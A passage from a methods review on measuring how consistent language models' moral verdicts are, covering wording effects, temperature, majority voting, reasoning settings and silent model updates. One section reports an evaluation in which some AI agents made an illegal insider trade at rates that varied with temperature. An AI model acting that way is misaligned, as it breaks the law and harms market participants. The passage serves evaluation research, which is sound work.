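The design may also rule out a meaningful main effect of wording. When a paraphraser rewrites each dilemma separately, as in the Moral Consistency Corpus, the third paraphrase of one dilemma does not correspond to the third paraphrase of another. Statisticians call such wordings *nested* within dilemmas, and a researcher can estimate only the variance between wordings of the same dilemma. Templates like those of Elkins and Chun make the same change to every dilemma. These wordings are *crossed* with dilemmas, so a researcher can separate the main effect of wording from its interaction with dilemma.

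### What yes/no verdicts do to the arithmetic

Modeling responses as a sum of effects works better for numerical ratings than for yes/no verdicts. If the model answers yes to a dilemma with probability *p*, the sampling variance of its verdict is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it answers yes 99% of the time. The residual component is therefore an average over dilemmas whose sampling variances may differ greatly.

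Rates also cannot go above 100%, so a wording that raises the rate of yes verdicts from 50% to 73% on one dilemma might raise it only from 95% to 98% on another. In probabilities, this looks like an interaction between wording and dilemma. In log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), both increases are about 1, so the wording has about the same effect on both dilemmas (own calculation). Changing the scale can therefore change the shares of variance. When Messing repeated the MMLU analysis in log-odds, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

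The researcher also has to ask at least some questions more than once with the same wording and order. Otherwise, the residual mixes sampling noise with any interaction left out of the statistical model. In a crossed design with one order and one answer per wording, sampling noise also can't be separated from the dilemma-by-wording interaction.

### How to spend ten calls

Variance components are most useful for planning. Suppose a pilot study finds a component of 0.15 for dilemmas, 0.03 for the dilemma-by-wording interaction and 0.04 for the residual. The researcher wants to know how the model's tendency to answer yes differs between dilemmas, and will average the verdicts on each one over *W* wordings with *R* answers per wording. The reliability of these averages is

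$$\frac{\sigma^2_d}{\sigma^2_d+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{dw}}{W}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{WR}}$$

Repeating a wording reduces only the last term, while adding a wording reduces the last two. The table gives results for several designs (own calculation).

| Wordings per dilemma | Answers per wording | Calls per dilemma | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
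| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.83 |

Ten calls give a reliability of 0.82 if they all use one wording and 0.94 if they are split evenly across five. Three calls with different wordings are more reliable than any number of calls with the same wording. Ten wordings asked once each are slightly more reliable than five asked twice, but they would not let the researcher check the variance components again, and ten good paraphrases are harder to write than five.

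A researcher who used only one wording could not distinguish the interaction from real differences between dilemmas, so the reliability calculated from ten repeats would be 0.18 ÷ 0.184, or 0.98 (own calculation). That figure is accurate for another ten answers to the same wording, but it greatly overstates how well the results would carry over to other wordings.

Zhu makes the same point about AI judges. When a study uses one judge with one prompt, the judge has no variance component of its own, because its errors merge with the components for the answers and the checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 made some mistakes as a judge, but the KR-20 computed from its checklist verdicts was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 computed from error-free verdicts. Measuring the effect of the judge's instructions therefore requires varying them.

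The formula leaves out the main effect of wording because that effect shifts every dilemma equally when all dilemmas get the same wordings. The effect matters if the researcher wants the actual rate of yes answers, for instance to check whether that rate exceeds a limit. Adding a wording component of 0.02 would lower the reliability to 0.74 for one wording asked ten times and to 0.91 for five wordings asked twice each (own calculation).

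### A graded scale with few surprises from resampling

Huang ran the most detailed study of this kind on moral verdicts in the summer of 2026. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on the 20 dilemmas from the free-text experiment. Most models were run at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. The main results use only 18 dilemmas because the two about a vet triggered refusals in some models.

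Huang measured a model's view without a yes/no question by having it rate two options: breaking a moral rule for the greater good, and keeping the rule. The model rated each option in twelve forms, which combined two scales (0–10 and 0–100), three questions (how acceptable the option is, how right it is, and whether one should choose it) and two scale directions. The model's *stance* on the dilemma is its average rating for breaking the rule minus its average rating for keeping it, and runs from −1 to +1.

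The stance varied moderately between forms, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 after subtracting sampling noise, while stances on different dilemmas covered most of the scale. In the median configuration, form accounted for 90.2% of the variance between a dilemma's form scores and resampling for 9.8%. Even at temperature 1, when a model rated the same form several times, its ratings were identical in 40% of cases.

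Huang gave each form four or five times, and the reported shares, including the 90.2%, seem to describe the averages of those repeats rather than single answers. If so, and assuming five repeats per form, resampling would account for about 35% of the variance in single ratings (own calculation). Not all of the variation between forms is inconsistency, because the largest part of it, 44.6%, came from the choice of question, and an option can be acceptable without being what one should do. The choice between the two scale lengths, which should make no difference, contributed only 2–3%.

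### Approve, oppose and the place on the page

A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?". If it answers no to both, it may favor the word "no", favor the answer printed last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang's crossed design is meant to separate these explanations.

The first step is to ask both questions with yes printed first and again with no printed first. For each order, let *d* be the share of answers that endorse the action when the question is "approve" minus the share that endorse it when the question is "oppose". Endorsing means answering yes to the first question and no to the second, so *d* should be zero. Then

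$$\text{word}=\frac{d_{\text{yes first}}+d_{\text{no first}}}{2},\qquad \text{position}=\frac{d_{\text{yes first}}-d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

In an invented example, when "yes" is listed first, the model says yes to "approve" 30% of the time and no to "oppose" 80% of the time, so *d*, the first share minus the second, is −0.5. When "no" is listed first, the shares are 40% and 60%, and *d* is −0.2. The word effect is the average of the two values, −0.35, a pull towards "no". The position effect is half their difference, −0.15, a pull towards whichever answer comes last. A test that always listed "yes" first would measure only the sum of the two effects, −0.5.

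This step can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming. To separate them, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", and varied the question, the meaning of the labels and their order, giving eight combinations. Averaging over these cancels the model's stance and any preference for a letter or position, which leaves a preference for the affirmative verdict itself. Huang calls this *verdict attachment*. The table shows it for three models without reasoning, on a scale from −1 to +1.

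| Model | *d* with yes first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models answered no to most questions of both kinds, but showed no clear preference for rejecting once the words "yes" and "no" were removed. Luna looked nearly unbiased in the yes/no test but had the largest verdict attachment of all the configurations. The result was similar when the labels were the numerals 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. Claude Sonnet 5, another recent model, showed the same pattern more weakly.

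Huang concludes that a balanced yes/no test can pass exactly those models whose largest bias it cannot detect. But "yes" is always also the affirmative verdict in such a test, so an attachment of +0.42 should appear in the word effect unless a pull towards the word "no" cancels it. The attachment may instead arise mainly when a model has to translate its verdict into a label.

In a further experiment, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two complete questions, one about each option, so that yes to one corresponded to no to the other. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, and a word effect of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. Huang accepts that the size of these components depends on how one reverses the question. The +0.42 figure therefore applies to Luna's answers to one type of prompt and may not reflect a general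 tendency to say yes.

Huang's intervals account for the uncertainty of generalizing from only 18 dilemmas. Of 276 components, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance, so biases of some kind are clearly common. Results for single models can be less reliable. For example, Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable answer to all four versions in only 43% of the matched sets of yes/no questions.

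### Robust, or tested on easy dilemmas?

Averages like these depend on the dilemmas. If a model is certain about every case, no change of wording or order will flip its verdict, however easily the same change would sway it in a closer one. Huang tries to separate the model from the test with a curve that has two parameters:

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance from the graded scale, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that it endorses the action under the two versions of a question. *Susceptibility*, *m*, measures how far switching versions shifts the model along the stance scale, and *s* is the width of the transition from no to yes. Huang calls *s* *decisiveness*, although a smaller value means a more decisive model.

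Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model's stance is 0, it endorses the action 73% of the time under one version and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. Where its stance is 0.8, the rates are 99% and 95%, a gap of 4 points. A model one-tenth as susceptible would have a gap of 5 points on the first dilemma (own calculations). A small gap can therefore come from a robust model on a hard dilemma or a susceptible model on an easy one, and we need to know the model's stance to distinguish the two.

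Three configurations with small average effects illustrate the difference:

- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas but hardly moved, and its fitted susceptibility to the answer word was −0.03. This is good evidence of robustness, although the interval from −0.12 to +0.09 leaves room for a moderate effect.
- Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit attributes its small average to strong stances that concealed a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option.
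- Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had an *s* of 0.03, so its verdicts switched almost at once from no to yes. With so few dilemmas near the switch, the data can't show how susceptible it is.

Temperature and *s* both affect how random the answers are, but temperature controls how the software samples from the model's probabilities, while *s* describes how strongly those probabilities follow the model's own ratings. Huang used a temperature of 1 throughout, and *s* still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. For two open models, the computed probability of each answer was also available. Comparing these probabilities with the sampled answers gave effective temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90, close to the setting, while *s* was between 0.27 and 0.30. When the models reasoned first, *s* roughly halved. Temperature does still affect the fitted *s*, which would double if the temperature were doubled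 for a choice between two one-word answers (own calculation).

There is little evidence that the fit predicts behaviour on new dilemmas. Huang fitted Haiku 4.5 on the original set and recorded predictions for ten new dilemmas before examining the yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. But assuming that the position effect would stay the same gave a better prediction than the fit did, and predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. Haiku 4.5 was also close to undecided on all ten, so the experiment did not test the most useful claim, that the fit can predict what happens when dilemmas become easier or harder.

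### When the choice of judge matters more than wording

Messing's results seem to point the other way. Three AI judges rated whether 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety test, were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. The main effect of wording was under 0.5%. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.)

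These are shares of the variance of the *average* safety score, not of single ratings. Leaving out temperature and the smallest terms, the formula for *N* responses, *V* wordings and *M* judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{judge}}}{VM}$$

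where an item is one response to be rated. Averaging over 141 items nearly eliminates anything that varies from item to item, while the judge component is divided only by three. Undoing the division shows how different single ratings are. The component for judges' disagreements about particular items would be more than fifty times the one for their overall leniency. Messing reports only that the item-by-wording interaction is below 5%. With five wordings, an interaction just under that limit would be slightly larger, for a single rating, than the component for differences between items within a hazard category (own calculations). Wording could therefore change many individual verdicts and still hardly affect the average.

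This is the main reason the two studies need not conflict. Messing examines what would change a safety score averaged over many items and several judges. Huang studies each model separately, so differences between models don't contribute to the variance. Messing's wordings also all keep the same answer format, while Huang reversed the question, reordered the answers and replaced their labels.

Even in the safety ratings, wording mattered more than its small main effect suggests. The interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4% of the variance, which means that a given wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. The items were also mostly easy, with 94% of ratings "safe", and Huang's curve suggests that such items would hide much of any judge's susceptibility.

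Messing projects that varying the judge and wording is a more cost-effective way to estimate an average accurately than repeating the same prompt. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one wording. Adding more items doesn't replace this variety. Messing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. Nominal 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording had roughly the right coverage of the average over all judges and wordings with 100 comparisons, but contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording.

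Averaging over judges and wordings reduces only the errors that differ between them. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate maths lessons from transcripts, using several prompting strategies. They measured error as the squared gap between a model's rating and how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and split the variance of that error into its sources. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance. Much of the rest was common to the models, and combining their ratings matched learning less well.

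## Temperature, decoding and reasoning before the verdict

When a model gives inconsistent moral verdicts, a researcher can lower the temperature, ask the question several times and take the most common answer, or have the model reason before it answers. All three change the consistency scores, but the first two leave most of the effect of wording in place. A low temperature can also hide how evenly the model's probabilities are split between verdicts.

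### What temperature does to a choice

Before each word, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word that could come next. Bonagiri and colleagues give the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P_T(k)=\frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Here $l_k$ is the score of word *k* and *T* is the temperature. A small *T* stretches the differences between scores, so the top word gets nearly all the probability. A large *T* shrinks those differences and makes the probabilities more even.

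The effect is easy to follow when the whole reply is a single yes or no. If *p* is the chance of a yes at temperature 1, the odds at temperature *T* are

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A 75% chance of a yes means odds of 3 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance.

Researchers studying moral verdicts have used very different temperatures, and this alone can make the same model look consistent in one study and erratic in another. The table shows how the 75% model would behave at the settings used in five studies (own calculation).

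| Temperature | Used by | Chance of a yes | Flip rate from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huang | 75% | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | Libert and colleagues | 83% | 28.5% |
| 0.6 | Oh and Demberg | 86% | 23.8% |
| 0.4 | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 94% | 11.3% |
| 0 | Mitsuyama and colleagues | 100% | 0% |

The noise floor that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured therefore applies only at a temperature of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the same four models would probably have given different verdicts on repeated runs of the same prompt much more often.

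Temperature alone doesn't determine how random a model's answers are, because the gap between its scores for the possible answers matters just as much. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, and the share of rating questions that got the same answer on every repeat ranged from 9.5% in one configuration to 78.5% in another.

In longer replies, the formula applies at every word, and the verdict depends on the whole sequence of words. Suppose a model opens its advice to Dana with "That" 40% of the time and then always advises silence. It opens with "Dana" 35% of the time and "She" 25% of the time, and then always advises reporting. At temperature 1, it advises reporting in 60% of replies. That share falls to 21% at temperature 0.1 (own calculation) and to zero at temperature 0, where the model always opens with "That". Lowering the temperature makes the most probable next word even more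 likely, but that word may not lead to the verdict that is most probable at temperature 1.

### What temperature zero hides

The formula cannot divide by a temperature of zero, so at that setting software always picks the top-scoring word. A model with a 51% chance of answering yes then answers yes on every run, as does a model with a 99% chance, so both get a perfect score for test-retest stability.

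The first model is still almost evenly split between yes and no, which a rewording can reveal. If a synonym lowers its chance of a yes from 51% to 49%, its verdict reverses on every run. A synonym that lowers the second model's chance from 99% to 55% has a far larger effect, but the verdict stays at yes. At temperature zero, then, a flip rate measures how often rewordings move the chance of a yes across 50%, but not how large the shifts are.

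Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities directly, if the company discloses them or the model is open. Huang did so for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, in a side experiment with the graded rating scale. Repeats of one form of a question typically gave exactly the same result, but the model's stance had a spread of 0.345 across forms that were meant to be equivalent. The measurement had no sampling noise, so the form of the question must have caused that spread.

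When a model's probabilities aren't available, repeated sampling at the temperature people use seems the best substitute. Testing at temperature zero is reasonable only if the finished product will also run at zero.

### Why answers still vary at zero

Models that run on a company's servers often give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where always taking the most likely next word should in principle produce the same reply. In the medical test by Mitsuyama and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 15% of cases at this setting.

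One cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers first, and to 0.6000000000000001 if it adds the first two first. A language model computes its scores from a huge number of such sums, which the hardware splits into parts and adds in parallel.

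How a server splits up its calculations can depend on how many other users' requests it is processing in the same batch. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores for the possible next words at busy and quiet times. Usually this makes no difference, because the top word is well ahead. But if two words are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. A long reply has many chances for a near-tie. Companies may also run the same model on different kinds of hardware, or in versions that store its numbers at different precision.

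The temperature setting may also have no effect. Huang notes that the interfaces for reasoning models reject any temperature other than the default. Some software drops settings that a model doesn't accept, so a researcher may believe a test ran at temperature 0 when it ran at 1.

### Eleven temperatures in one scenario

Libert and colleagues tested the effect of temperature in the published scenario where an AI agent can trade on inside information. They gave seven models the original wording at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each.

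Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never made the illegal trade at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, but its rate fell at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above.

DeepSeek's change of 48 points is about fifteen times its standard error (own calculation), so it can't be chance. Its rate varied by a similar amount, 49.5 points, when Libert and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 and changed only the wording and sentence structure. DeepSeek's rate would mean little if reported without the temperature.

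The single-word formula cannot produce DeepSeek's curve. It moves a probability towards 50% as the temperature rises. Given DeepSeek's 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6, it predicts about 69% at 0.1 and more at lower temperatures (own calculation), but DeepSeek hardly ever traded at zero. The agent writes a whole turn before or while it acts, so a higher temperature probably led it to write things it would not otherwise have written.

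The rates also show that the models were not deterministic at temperature zero. With a fixed prompt, a deterministic model would trade in either none or all of the 300 runs, but DeepSeek traded in 16 and Qwen in 5. Mistral's rate stayed between 59% and 76% throughout, so even at zero, at least about a quarter of its runs ended in the minority verdict. Rounding errors alone probably don't explain that much variation, and differences between servers may have contributed.

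Libert and colleagues also repeated the batch of 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature. The results differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. This variation, which they describe as a noise floor, was no smaller at temperature zero than at higher settings.

Ordinary sampling predicts a spread of this size. If each run is an independent draw with a 50% chance of a trade, the rate from 300 runs has a standard deviation of

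$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{300}}\approx 2.9\text{ points}$$

The highest and lowest of six such rates are on average 2.53 standard deviations apart, or 7.3 points. At a true rate of 30% the average gap is 6.7 points, and at 5.3% it is 3.3 points (own calculation). So if "3 to 10 points" means the gap between the highest and lowest batch, which is the natural reading, independent draws explain all of it. If it means a standard deviation, the upper figures are more than three times what independent draws would produce, and something must have shifted between batches.

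On the first reading, the spread depends on how often the model trades, not directly on the temperature. It is surprising that the verdicts are still random at temperature zero, but given that they are, this reading explains why the spread doesn't shrink there.

Libert and colleagues conclude that the choice of temperature did not cause the failures in their main experiment, which ran at 0.7. The evidence for this is thin because the temperature test used only one wording of a different scenario, so it cannot show how much paraphrases would have mattered at other temperatures.

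### Same question, other words, higher temperature

Bonagiri and colleagues tested models that are now outdated on 500 moral questions at several temperatures. They asked each question five times in identical wording and, in a separate condition, in five paraphrases, then scored how similar the answers were. As the temperature rose, consistency on the identical question fell, but consistency across paraphrases hardly changed.

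The two fictional models that advise Dana show when to expect this. Model A's verdict depends on the wording, while model B's is uncertain under every wording. The table gives the chance that two one-word answers disagree (own calculation).

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, same wording | 18% | 0% |
| Model A, different wordings | 56% | 60% |
| Model B, same wording | 48% | 26% |
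| Model B, different wordings | 49% | 32% |

Lowering model A's temperature eliminates disagreement among its answers to the same wording and slightly increases disagreement among its answers to different wordings. Lowering model B's temperature reduces both kinds of disagreement. The experiment's results match model A's pattern, which suggests that answers to paraphrases differed more because of the wording of the question than because of random sampling.

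That conclusion, however, is about the wording of the answers. A model tends to reuse the question's vocabulary, so answers to differently worded questions will look less alike even if they give the same advice, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a change of verdict. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model that doesn't depend on temperature. Their own results for identical questions contradict this general claim, and DeepSeek's 48 points are hard to reconcile with it. The results still support the narrower claim that lowering the temperature doesn't make a model's answers consistent across paraphrases.

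### Taking a vote

Another way to reduce noise is to ask the identical question several times and keep the most common verdict. If the model answers yes with a probability above one half, the majority of a large odd number of answers will almost certainly be yes. The table shows how quickly this reduces noise for two models (own calculation).

| Answers per vote | Majority says yes, *p* = 60% | Two votes disagree, *p* = 60% | Two votes disagree, *p* = 90% |
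|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 18% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% | 2% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Voting works very well when a model already gives one verdict much more often than the others. When it gives one only slightly more often, a dependable result takes about a hundred answers, and that result doesn't show how small the difference was. Temperature zero hides the difference too, but voting has the advantage of finding the most probable verdict rather than just the most probable next word.

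A vote averages out sampling noise but not the effect of wording, because every answer in it comes from the same wording. On average, model A's verdicts under two wordings differ 56.4% of the time with single answers, 59.7% with votes of five, and 60% with very large votes (own calculation).

Graded ratings rarely contain much sampling noise to average away. Resampling accounted for less of the variance than form did in all of Huang's configurations, and its highest share was 27.9%, in GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. Only 30 of the 414 combinations of configuration and dilemma had at least half of their variance from resampling, and for those, repeating the same prompt would have helped more than varying its form.

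One can also spread the votes over several wordings. Model A would then favour reporting, since it prefers yes under three of the five. The resulting answer doesn't depend on how one user phrases the question, but it does depend on the paraphrase set, and adding one more wording like the fourth would produce a tie. Such a vote is worth building into a product that can make the extra calls. It is a misleading measurement for a product that will answer each user once, because people who use wording 4 will still get the opposite advice.

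### Does reasoning steady the verdict?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before their answer. This reasoning is itself sampled, so each run may reason differently and reach a different verdict. Working through Dana's options might still make the verdict depend less on the choice of synonyms.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four reasoning models a sample of 1,200 forum dilemmas and edited versions of them. The models, all since superseded, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

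| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 17.2% |
| Claude with extended thinking | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.9% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that 19.4% is close to the 22–28% rates at which ordinary models changed their verdicts when given different instructions, and well above the 12.4% for edits to the story. They take this as evidence that deliberation does not remove the instability.

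Reasoning before the verdict doesn't prevent flips, but the comparison cannot show whether it makes them slightly less common, has no effect or makes them more common. This sample, like the posts in the instruction tests, was easier to flip than the main experiment's. Three of the four reasoning models also differ from the ordinary models in other ways, and without a noise floor for each model, we cannot tell how many of the flips would have happened on an unchanged prompt. Running the same model on the same dilemmas with reasoning on and off would be a much better test.

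The content of the reasoning is more informative. Three of the models show their reasoning, and another model checked 9,831 of these texts for verification, defined as re-examining the conclusion or considering another reading of the facts. It found verification in 45.8% of them. When the reasoning included verification under all three versions of the instructions, verdicts agreed across the versions 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it included none.

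When one model verified its reasoning on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, so the difficulty of the dilemma probably causes both the verification and the flips. The link between them therefore doesn't show that verification does harm. QwQ-32B verified most often and flipped most often. Its reasoning kept returning to the alternatives with "but wait", and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this deliberation performative. That is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but three models are too few to establish it.

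### Biases that reasoning shrinks and biases it leaves

Huang made a better comparison, testing the same models at different reasoning settings. The contrast between the approve and oppose questions, which should be zero, shrank in models that did a substantial amount of reasoning, by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5, on a scale where the largest possible bias is 1. Sonnet 4.5 also lost its preference for the words "yes" and "no" over arbitrary labels.

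Other models improved in only one respect. At its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly lost its preference for the answer printed last (from −0.13 to −0.02), but its response to the answer word did not detectably change. GPT-5.4 mini went from almost no contrast without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the preference for affirmative verdicts under neutral labels fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, an improvement not reflected in the contrast, which stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 throughout.

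With reasoning, Haiku 4.5's bias from the answer word shrank on average but did not go away. Its susceptibility to the answer word, as fitted by Huang's curve, fell by 59%, but the width of its transition from no to yes shrank even more. As a result, the ratio of susceptibility to width, which determines the word's effect on an evenly balanced dilemma, rose in magnitude from 1.11 to 1.21.

On a dilemma where Haiku mildly favours one side, with a stance of 0.4, the fitted curve implies that switching the answer word changes its rate of endorsement by 41 points without reasoning and 15 points with it. On a balanced dilemma, the change is 50 points without reasoning and 54 points with it (own calculation). Reasoning reduced the number of dilemmas on which the answer word mattered, but did not reduce its effect on those that remained.

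Reasoning also had different effects on the two open models in the side experiment. It cut Qwen's variation between equivalent rating forms by more than half, but left that variation unchanged in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano and increased that model's bias in the yes/no test.

The format of the answers can distort such comparisons. When Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at its maximum setting, the program that reads the yes/no answers accepted only 65% of them. Nearly all the rest were clear answers wrapped in emphasis marks, with a full stop inside the marks. The program accepted more answers on dilemmas where the model had a strong stance, so the losses were not random. Huang repeated the analysis with a more lenient program and again found the drop in the position effect.

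### Requested reasoning that never happened

Researchers can request reasoning through settings such as "low effort" or a maximum budget, but a model may still answer without any, depending on the question. Huang counted the tokens (pieces of text) that models used for reasoning. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and Luna on 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. At the maximum setting, it typically used 656.

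A study that compared Sonnet 5 with reasoning off and at low effort would therefore be comparing two mostly identical conditions. If the scores matched, the researcher might conclude that reasoning has no effect on moral consistency, even though the model had hardly reasoned in either condition. Reporting how much reasoning took place, along with the setting, would prevent this mistake.

The reasoning setting can change a model's behaviour even when the model does little reasoning. With reasoning off or at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about the two dilemmas involving a vet. With the 8,000-token budget it refused none, though it typically used only seven of those tokens.

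### Change under an unchanged name

Companies can alter a model, or the software around it, without changing the name researchers use to access it. Of the ten models in Huang's main experiment, only Sonnet 4.5 had a date in its name identifying the version. If a model changes between two rounds of a study, the researcher may mistake the effect for random variation or attribute it to something else that differed between the rounds.

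Sonnet 4.6's measured preference for the first answer shifted by 0.091 over seven weeks, although the model's name and the method of access stayed the same. The model also began to refuse the vet dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. The least stable part of its behaviour was how much it reasoned when it could choose the amount.

These shifts over time may explain part of the improvement in the reasoning results. Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum setting about two weeks after the other settings, and its position effect improved by 0.11 or 0.13, depending on the program that read the answers. A shift of 0.091 over seven weeks is not much smaller. A gradual change would have added only about 0.03 in two weeks (own calculation), but the change could also have come all at once in an update.

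A low retest score can come from ordinary resampling noise as well as from a change in the model. Luna had the lowest agreement when Huang repeated identical prompts, but its answers matched 85.7% of the time after about two weeks and 82.5% after about three days, and its average stance moved by less than 0.001. If the model had changed, one would expect more disagreement after the longer gap or a shift in the average, so resampling noise is the likelier cause.

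The way a prompt reaches the model can also change between rounds. Command-line programs for coding and similar work add instructions and tool descriptions that the researcher may never see. Even at its minimum settings, the Claude program added about 500 characters to each question. Ratings collected from Gemini 3 Flash through such a program differed in stance from a later series collected directly by an average of 0.335, more than the typical spread between different forms of the question. Some of that difference may be due to the passage of time.

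To separate these causes, a researcher can alternate between the conditions over the same days, using the same interface, and run the same set of prompts at the start and end of the study. If the average verdict on those prompts shifts by more than resampling would explain, the model or the system around it changed during the study.

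## Whether an inconsistent verdict is a mistaken one

Suppose a model answers that Dana should report her colleague and then, when someone rewords the question, that she should not. It is tempting to conclude that one of these answers must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The two wordings ask the same question.
2. That question has exactly one right verdict.
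3. The model gave a different verdict under each wording.
4. So at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

The conclusion does follow, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject a premise.

Fluri and colleagues built their consistency checks on a more general form of this argument, in which the true answers can differ but must be related in a known way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one forecast is wrong, and we know this before the tournament starts.

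Sometimes we can find out which answer was wrong. In one position, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0%. The move let White force mate, so the 68% estimate was wrong. We can't play out Dana's dilemma this way. The argument can show that a model has made a mistake about her case, but not what it should have answered.

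### At least half the flip rate

The argument also gives a minimum for how often a model is wrong. Take yes/no verdicts on dilemmas that each have one right verdict. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates under two wordings, and let *b* be the share of dilemmas on which both verdicts are wrong. The verdicts differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the flip rate is

$$F=(e_1-b)+(e_2-b)$$

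Rearranging gives the average error rate:

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}=\frac{F}{2}+b$$

One verdict in each flipped pair is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the flip rate (own derivation). A model that flips on 10% of pairs is therefore wrong at least 5% of the time. Its error rate could be as high as 95%, because the flip rate doesn't measure how often both verdicts in a pair are wrong.

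The minimum still holds with more than two possible verdicts, because two different verdicts cannot both be right. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. If every dispute had one right verdict, which they deny, at least 3.75% of the verdicts in those comparisons would have been wrong. Edits that change the question can lower this minimum. If 6% of the edits had done so and the verdict had flipped on all of them, the minimum would fall to 0.75% (own calculations).

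Sampling noise, on the other hand, should stay in the estimate of error. A researcher measuring the effect of wording has to subtract the noise floor, but a verdict that is wrong by chance is still wrong. The raw flip rate is therefore the right one to use here, and flips between repeats of an identical prompt also count as evidence of error. Fluri and colleagues likewise would not trust a model with high-stakes decisions if it contradicts itself, even through randomness alone.

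For a single dilemma with known probabilities, those probabilities can give a higher minimum error rate than half the pairwise flip rate does. The fictional models A and B both answer yes to Dana's question 58% of the time across the five wordings, so each is wrong 42% of the time if yes is right and 58% of the time if no is right. Half the pairwise flip rate would give minimums of only 28% for model A and 24% for model B (own calculations). Model A's verdicts vary with the wording and model B's vary by chance, but this difference doesn't affect their error rates.

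### When both verdicts may be acceptable

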